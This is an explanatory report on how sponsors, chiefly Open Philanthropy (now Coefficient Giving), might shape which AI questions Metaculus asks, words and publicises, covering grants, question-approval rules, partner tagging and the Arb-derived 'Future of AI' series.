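# Sponsor influence on which AI questions forecasting platforms ask

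## What could a sponsor influence on a forecasting platform?

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's probability estimates about future events and combines them into a single published forecast. One of the best known is Metaculus, which the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched in 2015. In this report, a sponsor is any person or body that pays for a platform, a tournament or a set of questions. Much of the money for Metaculus's work on artificial intelligence has come from philanthropies that also fund research on the dangers of AI, and critics suspect that these sponsors have influenced what Metaculus asks its forecasters.

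### How a question becomes a forecast

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them, whereas participants in a prediction market buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price stands for its probability. The rewards on Metaculus are mostly reputational. Once the outcome is clear, each forecaster receives a score under a scoring rule, a formula that rates a forecast against what happened. Under the formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasters score best on average by stating what they really believe. High scorers earn medals, with gold for the top 1%, and Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* lists further medals for comments and question writing. Some tournaments also offer cash, such as the Cup that Metaculus is running from August 2026 to January 2027, which has a prize pool of $5,000. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a firm whose charter binds it to stated public purposes.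 Metaculus (2022) explained its change to this status by pointing to its work with forecasters, nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics.

Besides its title, a forecasting question has a background section, which gives context but is not binding, and opening and closing dates, which set the period for forecasting. It also has resolution criteria, which fix in advance what will count as the event. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. They are hard to write because the author has to turn a vague idea such as "human-level AI" into an event that an outsider could check, a step known as operationalisation. The resolution is the ruling on how the question came out. On Metaculus, only administrators can issue one. They can also declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording failed to cover them.

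Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) illustrates these parts. The question opened on 23 August 2020 and closes in December 2199, or earlier if the event happens first. Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces, require a single software system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the machine and try to unmask it as an impostor. Given suitable robotic parts and written instructions, the same system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must also average at least 90% on a set of test questions from many fields of expertise.

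Because the answer is a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus combines these curves into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It hides this prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not influence later ones. In the second half of 2026, with about 1,900 people forecasting, the median date for general AI was 8 November 2030. Forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before 26 March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036.

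### Why philanthropies pay for AI forecasts

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the leading philanthropy concerned with AI safety. It directs grants for several donors, chiefly the foundation of Asana co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Coefficient Giving believes AI could soon outperform people at nearly all kinds of mental work, which could bring enormous benefits or serious dangers. Outside estimates of how soon this will happen and which dangers will come first are therefore useful to it.

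In 2022 it gave Metaculus $5.5 million in core funding. This is platform support, money for running or improving a site that isn't tied to particular questions. A sponsor can also pay for commissioned questions, which a platform writes on a subject the sponsor has named.

There is a reasonable case for giving sponsors some say in the questions. Sylvain Chevalier, writing for Metaculus, argued that trustworthy and readable forecasts are of little use if the questions are wrong, and that to get them right "we need to work closely with the people seeking the answers". A forecast that doesn't bear on anyone's decision is wasted effort, and the people with decisions to make often have the budget to sponsor questions. But working closely with sponsors to make questions useful to them also gives them a chance to shape those questions.

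### Five points of influence

A sponsor could influence the subject of a question, how that subject is turned into a specific, measurable question, the prize money and prominence that attract forecasters to it, how it is resolved, and how widely the result is publicised. A sponsor could do all of this even if every forecaster answered honestly.

A sponsor may have more to gain from influencing a platform's questions than its answers, because competent answers seem plentiful and published questions few. Forecasters also have a reason to resist pressure on their answers, since shifting a probability to please a funder can be expected to worsen their score. Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Wilson (2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) found ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters ahead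 of a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. Alexander also complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions.

A sponsor could influence question selection, the choice of which events to ask about. Alongside the general AI question, Metaculus carries a series on the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the second half of 2026, its forecasters put the chance of human extinction by that point at 1% and expected the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year. A sponsor that had paid for only one of these questions would have led visitors reading about general AI to think about either survival or prosperity, without changing any forecast. Publishing even a 1% forecast presents extinction as something worth estimating. Media scholars call this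 agenda-setting, which means influencing what people think about rather than what they conclude. Metaculus also tries to approve just enough questions for each to get proper attention, so a commissioned question may keep another one out.

The way a question defines AI can move the headline date by years. In January 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set a lower bar than the general AI question, which opened seven months later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes its tasks as easy for a typical college graduate. They include solving the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In autumn 2025 the community expected the weakly general system in October 2027 and the general one in June 2033,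 more than five and a half years later. By the second half of 2026 the forecasts were September 2027 and November 2030, a little over three years apart.

Both titles contain the words "general AI system". A sponsor who wanted to convey urgency could ask for the weaker definition, one who wanted to convey calm could ask for the stricter one, and the same crowd would honestly supply both dates. A single clause can have a similar effect. A system that passed every written test but could not build the Ferrari would leave the general AI question open, however many office jobs it had taken over. A system might also manage every task without being able to replace most people who work at desks, since none of the tasks amounts to holding down a job. There is no neutral wording to use instead. Chevalier concedes that checkable questions about large matters tend to be either too narrow to be useful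 or too loose to forecast.

Prize money and prominence affect who forecasts a question. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI, while 14 have forecast deaths from infectious disease five years after AGI. Laughlin's blog post *Metaculus* mentions a $50,000 tournament on the development of AI, ten times the pool of the current Cup. Under the rules in force since March 2024, a forecaster's share of a pool rises with the square of their total score. Metaculus adopted this rule to encourage people to forecast every question and to do so early. A question in a tournament with a large pool therefore gets attention that it would otherwise get only if forecasters found it interesting.

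The make-up of the crowd matters because a median can shift without anyone changing their mind. In Metaculus's example, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% produce a community prediction of 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the prediction drops to 50%. Metaculus also says that the wisdom of crowds works by balancing out individual biases, provided that the whole group doesn't lean the same way. If prizes for AI questions mainly attracted people who already expected rapid progress, the median forecast date for general AI would be earlier, even though they all forecast sincerely. This doesn't establish whether prizes do attract such people.

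A sponsor could also influence how a question is resolved, because resolution can require judgement. The Turing test in the general AI question counts only if it is "well-designed to the estimation of Metaculus Admins", and a "sufficiently similar" test will also do. Suppose a company announces that its system has passed a test before friendly judges, with every other condition already met. If the administrators accepted the test, they would date the arrival of general AI to that month, and if not, the question would stay open, perhaps for years. A sponsor with influence over them might prefer either ruling. Their discretion is limited, because Metaculus follows the written text wherever it can, and changing the meaning of an open question would be unfair to people who had already forecast. For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council of one or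 more people with authority to rule, and the choice of members then deserves as much scrutiny as the question's wording. A sponsor could also affect the date without approaching the administrators, by paying for the demonstration needed to test the system and announce the result publicly.

Publicity is the stage furthest from the forecasters and probably the easiest to influence. The Decoder promised "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline, but the January 2026 date was for the weakly general system, as the article explains. The question was still open when that month ended. Whether or not a sponsor was involved, a sponsor's press office could make the same choice of question, or choose among the figures for a single question. From the late-2026 forecast for general AI, it could truthfully announce either a one-in-four chance of arrival before April 2028 or an even chance that general AI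 would not have arrived by November 2030.

A sponsor could also influence when a forecast is published. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI was April 2030 in early 2025 and June 2033 that autumn. In mid-2026 Metaculus showed February 2033, before the date fell back to November 2030. The sponsor might also affect who sees the work. Metaculus says it will share the best essays from its forecasting contests with the effective altruism community, whose members may already be particularly interested in AI risk.

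### Three versions of the suspicion

People who suspect that sponsors skewed a platform's AI questions may mean that the platform asks too many of them, asks about the wrong AI milestones, or focuses too much on AI risk. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a platform might have only a few AI questions, all about extinction, or it might have hundreds about AI test scores and none about risk.

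The complaint that a platform asks too many AI questions is about the subjects they crowd out, such as elections, epidemics or the climate. To test it, one can count the platform's questions by subject over several years, regardless of what the AI questions contain. These counts can then be compared with the dates of grants and with the counts from platforms that have other sources of income.

Another worry is that a platform treats the arrival of one general AI system as the milestone to watch because its sponsors picture the future that way, when the slow spread of narrower tools through hospitals and offices might matter more to most people. Counting questions does little to show whether this is happening. The evidence has to come from comparing definitions, such as those of weakly general and general systems, and seeing how much the forecasts change. Even then, some of the dispute will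 remain because people disagree about which changes are important.

To establish whether a platform asks too many questions about AI risk, someone has to read its AI questions and sort them. The mid-2026 list on Metaculus included a question in the "Ragnarök" series on global catastrophe, about whether AI would be the cause, which had 468 forecasters. It also included a question on whether a song made by AI would enter the Billboard Hot 100. Those two are easy to classify, but a question on whether the United States will require cybersecurity around AI models is harder, because it concerns both a danger and an ordinary piece of legislation. The result of any tally will depend on how the person sorting treats such cases, and on whether a question with 468 forecasters counts for more than one with a dozen.

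A list weighted toward AI would still not show that sponsors' money was the cause. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies, and Metaculus lists effective altruism and AI among its priority subjects. The general AI question was nearly two years old when the $5.5 million grant arrived. Founders and users who already cared about AI could have produced much the same list without sponsors, so showing sponsor influence requires separating what sponsors added from what Metaculus would have asked anyway.

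## Who has paid for AI forecasting on Metaculus, and for what?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest known sponsor of Metaculus. By November 2025 it had listed five awards to the platform, totaling $11,882,400. Only a small part of that money paid for forecasts on a subject the funder had named, so if the funder influenced the AI questions, it probably did so indirectly.

### The grants and their stated purposes

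The earliest award was a $100,000 contract from Open Philanthropy for work on forecasting the future of machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from data. Open Philanthropy classed the contract under potential risks from advanced AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his writing on those risks, assessed and recommended it as an external investigator who was not on the full-time staff. Open Philanthropy titled the contract "AI Forecasting Tournament", so it may have helped pay for Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a tournament with a $50,000 prize pool.

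Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, dates the funder's earlier support under this contract to July 2019. That was six months before the weakly general AI question opened and thirteen months before the general one, so the funder was already paying Metaculus for AI forecasts when both questions appeared. The contract's short public description does not connect it to either question.

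Three platform grants followed. The first, $5.5 million in May 2022, was for improving the site and its services, and Good Ventures expected it to help with planning in areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* gives a milder reason for the next $3 million, which is to make forecasts more accurate in fields relevant to Open Philanthropy's work, such as AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* repeats that reason for a further $2.75 million and mentions that Metaculus can run tournaments on specific topics for organisations.

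The remaining award, $532,400, paid for tournaments comparing how well people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make forecasts. It came from Open Philanthropy's call for projects to test AI agents on consequential tasks.

Metaculus also received money from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects useful to the effective altruism movement. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports two grants totalling $308,043 and mentions two smaller, earlier grants from a sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund.

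| Date | Sponsor | Amount | Stated purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning | Commissioned |
| Mid-2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $234,543 | Staff pay, about ten tournaments, better tools and an impact survey | Mixed |
| Mid-2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $73,500 | A question author for a year, plus prize money | Commissioned |
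| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and its services | Platform |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Work on the platform | Platform |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Work on the platform | Platform |
| By November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with humans | Commissioned |

Platform support makes up $11.25 million of Open Philanthropy's listed total, or about 95%. Adding the 2021 grants lowers that share to between 92% and 94%, depending on how one classifies the mixed grant. The $100,000 contract, the only award that bought forecasts about AI as a subject, is less than 1% of the total.

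A small commission can have more influence than these percentages suggest. Of the $73,500 grant, $20,000 went to prizes and the other $53,500 was to employ an "EA Question Author" for a year. According to Daniel and colleagues, this person would write questions and would probably also help decide which causes and topics the tournaments covered. The grant therefore bought influence over question selection for about a hundredth of the cost of the first platform grant. It wasn't specific to AI, which was one of five suggested tournament subjects, alongside biosecurity, animal welfare, climate change and global poverty. The Infrastructure Fund was also not wholly independent of Metaculus's main sponsor, Open Philanthropy, which had awarded the fund $500,000.

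The $532,400 award, by contrast, could pay for a lot of forecasting by AI without adding any questions about AI. Its description fits the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series, which compares bots with human forecasters on questions about many kinds of real-world events. Metaculus' *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* announced four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes. The series was still running in summer 2026, when Wilson counted 274 bots. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits so that entrants could use their models for free, and Chevalier offered entrants credits from both companies for the spring 2026 tournament. Both companies have a commercial interest in how their models rank, and free access may encourage entrants to build on those models instead of a competitor's.

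Coefficient Giving no longer runs a separate forecasting programme. It had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning, but in a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals*, it warned applicants that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. A platform that could once have asked for money to improve forecasting in general may now have to explain how its forecasts help AI policy or safety. This may not be a large change, because Open Philanthropy had already placed its forecasting team within its portfolio on global catastrophic risks.

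### How platform support could shape the questions

A general grant can change which questions a platform asks by allowing it to hire people. In July 2022, two months after the $5.5 million award, Metaculus advertised for an AI Forecasting Lead to develop "a comprehensive AI forecasting agenda". By September it had promoted one of its engineers, Lawrence Phillips, to the post and was looking for two analysts and another engineer to work with him.

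Williams (2022) posted a recruitment announcement, *Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting*, on two online forums in October, one for effective altruists and the other, LessWrong, popular with people who worry about AI risk. The announcement said that AI promised "both enormous risks and opportunities for society" and invited applicants to help humanity through a crucial period. The advertised work included modelling the course of AI, running tournaments and "writing forecasting questions that are informative and revealing", so the team would write AI questions whether or not a sponsor asked for any.

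It is less clear that Open Philanthropy's money paid for this team. At about the same time, Metaculus's chief technology officer told applicants for software engineering jobs that the company was "well funded by Open Philanthropy" and could offer competitive salaries (Dan, *Metaculus has new software roles*). His remark and its timing suggest that the grant supported the company's expansion as a whole. Metaculus said it created the AI team because its mission of helping with the world's most important and complex problems had led it to focus on AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change. AI and biosecurity match dangers that the funder had named in May, but climate change does not, so Metaculus was not simply copying its sponsor's priorities.

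The hope of another grant may matter as much as the money already received. The second platform grant came eleven months after the first, and the third a year after that. Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for the grants, so managers planning to apply again knew which forecasts it valued. They had good reason to have plenty of AI and biosecurity questions to point to, and Open Philanthropy didn't need to request them. It was also a possible customer, because its forecasting team managed forecasting services for colleagues as well as making grants, and Metaculus sold such services.

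There are good reasons to doubt that this pressure decided much. A large part of the work of running a forecasting site has nothing to do with the subject of the questions, and helps someone forecasting a Brazilian election as much as someone forecasting general AI. During 2024 Metaculus rewrote its software and made the code public, and it later added automatic translation into four languages. Metaculus (2025) reported that a third of the people contributing code were from outside the company and that a dozen organisations had made their own copies of it.

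Platform support may even protect question selection from sponsor influence. A company that lives on commissions has to choose questions its clients will pay for, whereas one with a general grant can turn down a narrow or self-serving request, or spend staff time on a subject that has no buyer. The high proportion of platform support is reassuring in this respect, but the protection is weaker if nearly all the general money comes from one funder, because the platform can then turn down any client except that funder.

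The grant dates offer a way to test the two accounts. Open Philanthropy's list from November 2025 contains no platform grant later than April 2024. If hope of renewal drove the choice of questions, the share of questions about AI might have risen before each spring award and fallen once the awards stopped. The test would have to account for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which widely increased interest in AI.

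### Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute

Metaculus had a tie to AI safety before any of these grants. The Future of Life Institute describes Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre as its president and chief executive (*Anthony Aguirre*), and the OECD's AI policy website also lists him as president of Metaculus (*Anthony Aguirre*). Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that he started the two organisations at the same time and for connected reasons. He said that people who wanted to steer the future needed some idea of what might happen, and he wanted to find out who was good at predicting it. He meant Metaculus to serve the institute and anyone else trying to plan ahead.

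The institute is an advocate as well as a research funder. It published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, and when Filan spoke to Aguirre it still wanted a pause in work on AGI. It also favours compulsory licences for the most advanced systems. These policies look more urgent if AGI is expected soon, so the institute, which is led by one of Metaculus's founders, has an interest in the date predicted in the platform's best-known forecast.

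Aguirre said that Metaculus had been of "surprisingly little" use to the institute, because once someone has defined an event carefully, hardly any decision depends on whether its probability is 70% or 80%. He found more value in the work before the forecast, when people decide what they need to know and operationalise it. He made an exception for the arrival of AGI, saying that a Metaculus date of 2030 instead of 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think about.

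The institute has an interest in the forecast but does not appear to have paid for any contest or set of questions on Metaculus, though it is hard to be sure without a complete public list of sponsors. Aguirre described his job at the institute as close to full-time, and in 2022 Metaculus had a separate chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, who announced the AI team. His influence was probably strongest in the early years, when the founders were deciding what kind of site Metaculus would be.

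### Sponsors and partners with other interests

The asset manager Bridgewater Associates, by contrast, uses its Metaculus contest to find talented recruits. The contest returned in February 2025 with a $25,000 prize pool and attracted more than 17,000 entrants, over ten times the previous year's number. A series run with the blogger Scott Alexander had about 3,000 entrants at the time. The chance of a job at Bridgewater probably drew more people than the prize money did, so the size of a prize pool is only a rough guide to how much attention a sponsor can buy.

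The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published Metaculus's probabilities in its respiratory disease outlook for the 2024–25 season, the first time it had included such estimates. Eight of the platform's professional forecasters also supplied it with regular analysis. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) collected forecasts from Metaculus users, outside experts and professional forecasters to judge how far the United States would cut foreign health aid. GiveWell is less independent of Open Philanthropy than the CDC is, because Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures.

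Journalists and academics have brought other subjects to Metaculus. The platform covered the 2024 elections with Kiko Llaneras of the Spanish newspaper *El País*. It offered $1,500 in prizes for a Portuguese-language tournament and $2,500 for predictions on questions from Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy. It also offered $2,500 in a contest with Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that was inspired by effective altruism. The contest's questions ranged from bird flu to the fate of the US Department of Education, and one asked whether a major AI company would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI.

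Bridgewater's prizes and these three smaller pools add up to $31,500, slightly more than the $30,000 that the AI benchmark series offered for the first quarter of 2025. But bots compete for the benchmark prizes, so the comparison doesn't show that Metaculus was paying people to forecast AI instead of elections and epidemics.

Several of these partners asked about AI without any known payment from an AI-risk philanthropy. Metaculus' *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series with Timothy B. Lee* presents questions inspired by a technology journalist's newsletter. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* has $10,000 in prizes and takes all its questions from readers, who suggested questions about AI, politics, international affairs and culture. The contest shows that AI questions reach the site without a grant to pay for them, but it is weak evidence of what the wider public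 would ask, because many of those readers are themselves interested in AI risk.

Sponsors who worry about AI have also paid for questions on other matters, so a sponsor's main concern does not reliably predict which questions it will fund. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, considered AI one of the gravest risks to humanity. In October 2022, weeks before FTX collapsed, Metaculus used a Future Fund grant to open a tournament on measures of global progress from Our World in Data. Participants predicted each measure at intervals up to a hundred years ahead.

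### What is not public

Metaculus's total revenue is unknown, so it is impossible to say how much the company depends on Open Philanthropy. The 95% figure shows how one funder divided its own awards, not how much of Metaculus's income came from that funder. American charities have to file public accounts, but Metaculus is a privately held company. When it became a public benefit corporation, it promised to report each year on its commitments to forecasters, decision-makers and public access, but it did not promise to publish its accounts.

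The amount of commissioned work is uncertain too. Open Philanthropy said it doesn't usually publish pages about contractor agreements and had made an exception for the $100,000 contract. There may have been other unpublished contracts, so the 5% of its awards that paid for specific projects is a minimum. It is also unclear how much companies and public agencies paid in fees. Bridgewater's contest, for example, had a $25,000 prize pool, but that figure doesn't include what Bridgewater paid Metaculus to run it.

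Some of the forecasting has been private. In a job advertisement for an analyst on its AI team, Metaculus said that some reports would be public and others would be confidential and inform decisions by "influential organizations". Confidential work can't influence what the public thinks about, but it takes up the time of people who might otherwise write public questions, and outsiders can't tell who commissioned it.

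Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) introduces a public series, open until 2048, that builds on key questions identified by Arb Research, a research consultancy. Readers can tell from this that Arb chose the subjects, but not whether a client paid it to do so.

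## How does a sponsor's interest become a published question?

Users propose some Metaculus questions, staff write others, and some come through projects with partners, Metaculus's term for outside organisations it works with. Some partners pay, which makes them sponsors, while others contribute expertise or publicity.

### Who writes the questions and who approves them

Any logged-in Metaculus user can propose a question. Community Moderators, who are elected volunteers, usually review it within a week or two and, according to the platform's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, reject anything that is far from ready. Metaculus also reserves "a free hand in editing" submissions, according to its *FAQ*. Authors can change their text until a moderator approves it, and moderators can change it until forecasting begins. Administrators can edit at any time but try not to alter the terms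 once people have forecast, so anyone who wants to influence the wording has to act early.

This route favours AI questions even without a sponsor. Metaculus's focus areas include AI and effective altruism, and it gives lower priority to proposals outside its focus areas, especially if they would take moderators a lot of work. A rough proposal about AI risk may therefore appear sooner than an equally rough one about housing. Sponsors can also use this route. The guidelines don't ask authors to name their employers, and Metaculus will post a question anonymously on request. A foundation's employee could therefore propose a question without readers knowing where it came from, though it is unknown whether anyone has done this.

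Staff write many of the questions themselves. Metaculus says that moderators review the questions users propose, but it doesn't mention a review of questions from staff. Its staff include the AI team it built up after its first platform grant in 2022.

Metaculus advertises a three-step process for clients. First, the client explains its goals and Metaculus draws up a proposal. Metaculus then breaks the client's problem into questions. Finally, the tournament opens, and Metaculus summarises the forecasts and reasoning for the client. The client chooses the subject and Metaculus writes the questions, as it did for Bridgewater's 2025 contest, which had 46 questions based on the firm's "strategic topics". None of the steps gives the client a right to approve the questions. But a client can presumably ask for changes to the proposal before agreeing to it, and staff who hope for repeat business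 have a reason to consider them.

One commission can also lead to questions on more than one platform. In 2019, the year of its $100,000 contract, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, covering 111 questions. Hypermind, another forecasting platform, ran the same questions in parallel.

Some partners name a subject and also help write the material that forecasters use. In the AI Pathways project, Metaculus worked with the Future of Life Institute to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning the danger that AI with the wrong goals destroys humanity or its prospects. The institute's policy team and Metaculus's AI forecasters together wrote four scenarios for the world in 2030, which they used in a workshop for experts and professional forecasters. The institute, which campaigns for a pause in AGI work, therefore helped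 decide which futures the participants considered. Metaculus calls the institute a partner, which does not necessarily mean that it paid.

Clients may have even more control over tournaments for bots. Metaculus' *Work With Us* invites organisations to "set up your own tournament of questions", in public or in private.

### What the rules prevent

Metaculus's written rules restrict the wording of a question much more than its subject. Question writers have to use a neutral tone and represent the topic fairly, as they would on Wikipedia. Under Metaculus's *Question Approval Checklist*, the headline shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria, and two moderators or administrators should review anything highly controversial. These rules would stop a sponsor from asking when reckless companies will lose control of their machines, but the sponsor could still ask twenty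 neutrally worded questions about loss of control and none about medicine.

The rules leave some room even on wording. Metaculus encourages authors to explain in the background section why their question matters, and recommends quoting predictions by public figures or institutions. A question about extinction could therefore open with a famous scientist's warning and still be neutral in tone. The checklist also allows exceptions to all its rules, although it advises moderators to get a second opinion first.

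Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers the question important enough to justify the effort. This rule is intended to save time, but it may affect the choice of AI questions more than any other. It makes it harder for a sponsor to get a vague question accepted and argue about its meaning later. It also favours events that are easy to count or look up. An administrator can check a test score, a treaty or a company announcement in minutes, whereas measuring how much office work AI has taken over would require a research project.

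Metaculus can avoid this problem by asking about official statistics. Its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which Chevalier announced in April 2026, includes a forecast that US employment will fall by about 3% over the next decade, whereas the government projects growth of about 3%. Employment figures are easy to look up, but employment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

Metaculus decides when to apply the exception for important questions. If a sponsor offers to pay for a difficult resolution, the rule doesn't specify whether that should count in the question's favour.

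Questions also have to pass what Metaculus calls the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could tell definitively whether the event had happened. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that has difficulty passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators didn't give it. That is close to the central fear of many people who fund AI safety, so the test can hinder them as well as help them. Metaculus advises authors to replace such a question with several specific ones. Someone then has to decide which events represent the larger fear, and a sponsor could influence that decision.

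The rules on resolution are stricter. Only administrators can resolve questions, and neither authors nor other users can reserve the ruling for themselves, though a question's criteria can require administrators to rely on something an outside body publishes. But the checklist doesn't cover who funds that body, so a foundation could pay for the survey or index that settles a question it had commissioned. Under Metaculus' *Community Guidelines*, forecasters should declare conflicts of interest when they argue about a resolution, but the guidelines' example is the points a forecaster stands to win, and they don't mention sponsors.

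None of these rules covers prize money, prominence or publicity. Metaculus settles those with its partners as a matter of business.

### Named partners and Greek letters

Metaculus has had a policy on disclosing partners since 1 October 2020, when it published *Our New Partnership System*. It promised to post questions developed with outside organisations from a marked account, Metaculus-Partners, and to tag each one with the partner's name. A partner that preferred to stay unnamed would get two Greek letters as a pseudonym. Metaculus compared this anonymity to the privacy it gives forecasters. It also promised to tell users whenever a question was connected to work with an outside organisation.

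The comparison with forecasters is weak because an anonymous forecaster still receives a score that readers can use to judge how far to trust the predictions, but there is no score for choosing subjects fairly. Readers can tell from two Greek letters that an outsider was involved, but not whether it sells AI chips or campaigns against AI, which they would need to know to judge its influence.

Metaculus's partner tags outlasted its rule about a single marked account, if it ever applied that rule strictly. *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (RyanBeck, 2023), posted in December 2023, asked how many companies would say they intended to follow a G7 code of conduct. The question has an "Effective Institutions Project" tag, but it came from RyanBeck's own account instead of Metaculus-Partners. Metaculus made a similar arrangement with Ought, a developer of forecasting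 tools, whose contests would appear under its own username with a partner tag.

Metaculus now tends to name partners on the page for a tournament or report. It launched the labour hub in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation, and it credits OpenAI and Anthropic on the page for its 2026 bot tournaments. It also states that Coefficient Giving, its largest sponsor, commissioned a September 2025 report that forecast the budgets of two American science agencies.

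Readers can easily miss a question's sponsor or partner, depending on how they find the question. In mid-2026 Metaculus listed its AI questions with their forecasts and the number of people forecasting, but without sponsors or partners. One was whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic AI chips. It closely matches a question in the Chinese AI Chips Tournament, which Metaculus ran to support research by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

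It is unclear whether Metaculus still uses the pseudonyms. They don't appear in its current account of who creates questions, and the company doesn't seem to have repeated or withdrawn its 2020 promise. An AI question from an unnamed partner might therefore be marked with two Greek letters or not marked at all.

Better labelling also wouldn't fix the tagging system's limited scope. Tags are required only for questions that come out of work with a particular organisation, so the system doesn't cover platform support, which makes up nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money. If a general grant pays the salary of an analyst who writes fifty AI questions, none of those questions needs a tag.

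### From Arb's list to the "Future of AI" series

Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions behind Metaculus's "Future of AI" series from Arb Research because it wanted more accurate models of AI progress. In 2023, Arb researchers Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin compiled *AI safety forecasting questions*, the resulting list of several hundred items.

The list has thirteen categories. The first three are the speed of progress in AI capabilities, safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and regulation and corporate governance. Others cover who will lead AI research, military uses, how general and independent future systems will be, warning signs, attempts to slow AI down, and the opinions of researchers, the public and effective altruists. Two more cover other kinds of catastrophe and miscellaneous items. Another covers the harm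 that effective altruists and others worried about AI might do by getting things wrong, so Open Philanthropy was also paying for questions about the failings of people who shared its concerns.

Arb rated each question's importance from one to three stars. It sorted most of the three-star questions by use, marking some for forecasting tournaments and others for research projects, data collection or rough calculations. It also marked some as hard or impossible to resolve, but called the line between these and the tournament questions "fairly arbitrary".

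Arb recommended putting the tournament questions on a platform such as Metaculus, Polymarket or Manifold. If only one could be used, it preferred Manifold, where people bet with play money. Metaculus had already run a large AI tournament with limited success, and Arb thought Manifold might do better. Arb also noted that Metaculus would exclude more of the listed questions because it requires questions to be explicit and rigorous.

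Metaculus opened its series on 31 January 2024. It thanked Will Aldred, an analyst on its AI team, for developing a subset of Arb's list, so it appears that he chose the subset, rather than Arb or Open Philanthropy. In the announcement, Metaculus thanked Arb's four researchers and linked to their list, which named the funder in its first paragraph, but the announcement itself didn't mention Open Philanthropy. It gave the purpose of the series as "more accurate models of future AI progress", the same words Arb had used for Open Philanthropy's aim. Metaculus may not have broken its 2020 promise, since Open Philanthropy had commissioned the list from Arb, but most readers would not have known that the platform's main sponsor had also paid for the list.

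The announcement mentions questions on the most advanced AI models, companies' safety teams and the EU's AI Act, which fall under Arb's first three categories. The table compares five of Arb's entries with the matching Metaculus questions.

| Subject | Arb's entry | Arb's rating | Question on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields medallists | How many will have spent a year on AI safety research by 2025, 2030 or 2040 | Three stars | Whether any will have done so before 2026, 2030 or 2036 |
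| Safety teams | Whether a leading lab will lack one by 2026, 2030, 2034 or 2045 | Three stars, tournament | Whether a leading lab will lack one in 2026, 2030 or 2036 |
| US–China treaty | Whether both will sign one designed to stop a dangerous AI arms race | Three stars, tournament | Whether both will sign one that controls or monitors AI development |
| Pause in training | Whether OpenAI or DeepMind will announce one for safety reasons by the end of 2026 | Three stars, tournament | Whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will announce one before 2026 |
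| New leading labs | How many labs will reach the front rank within two years of their founding, by 2035 | One star | The same, before 2030 |

Metaculus has questions on safety teams, on a pause, and on winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The last, *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI safety research*, carries the "Future of AI" tag. Some of these questions may not have started with Arb, because Metaculus says it had published part of the series before matching it to the list. If the question on new labs came from Arb, Aldred was not simply following the star ratings.

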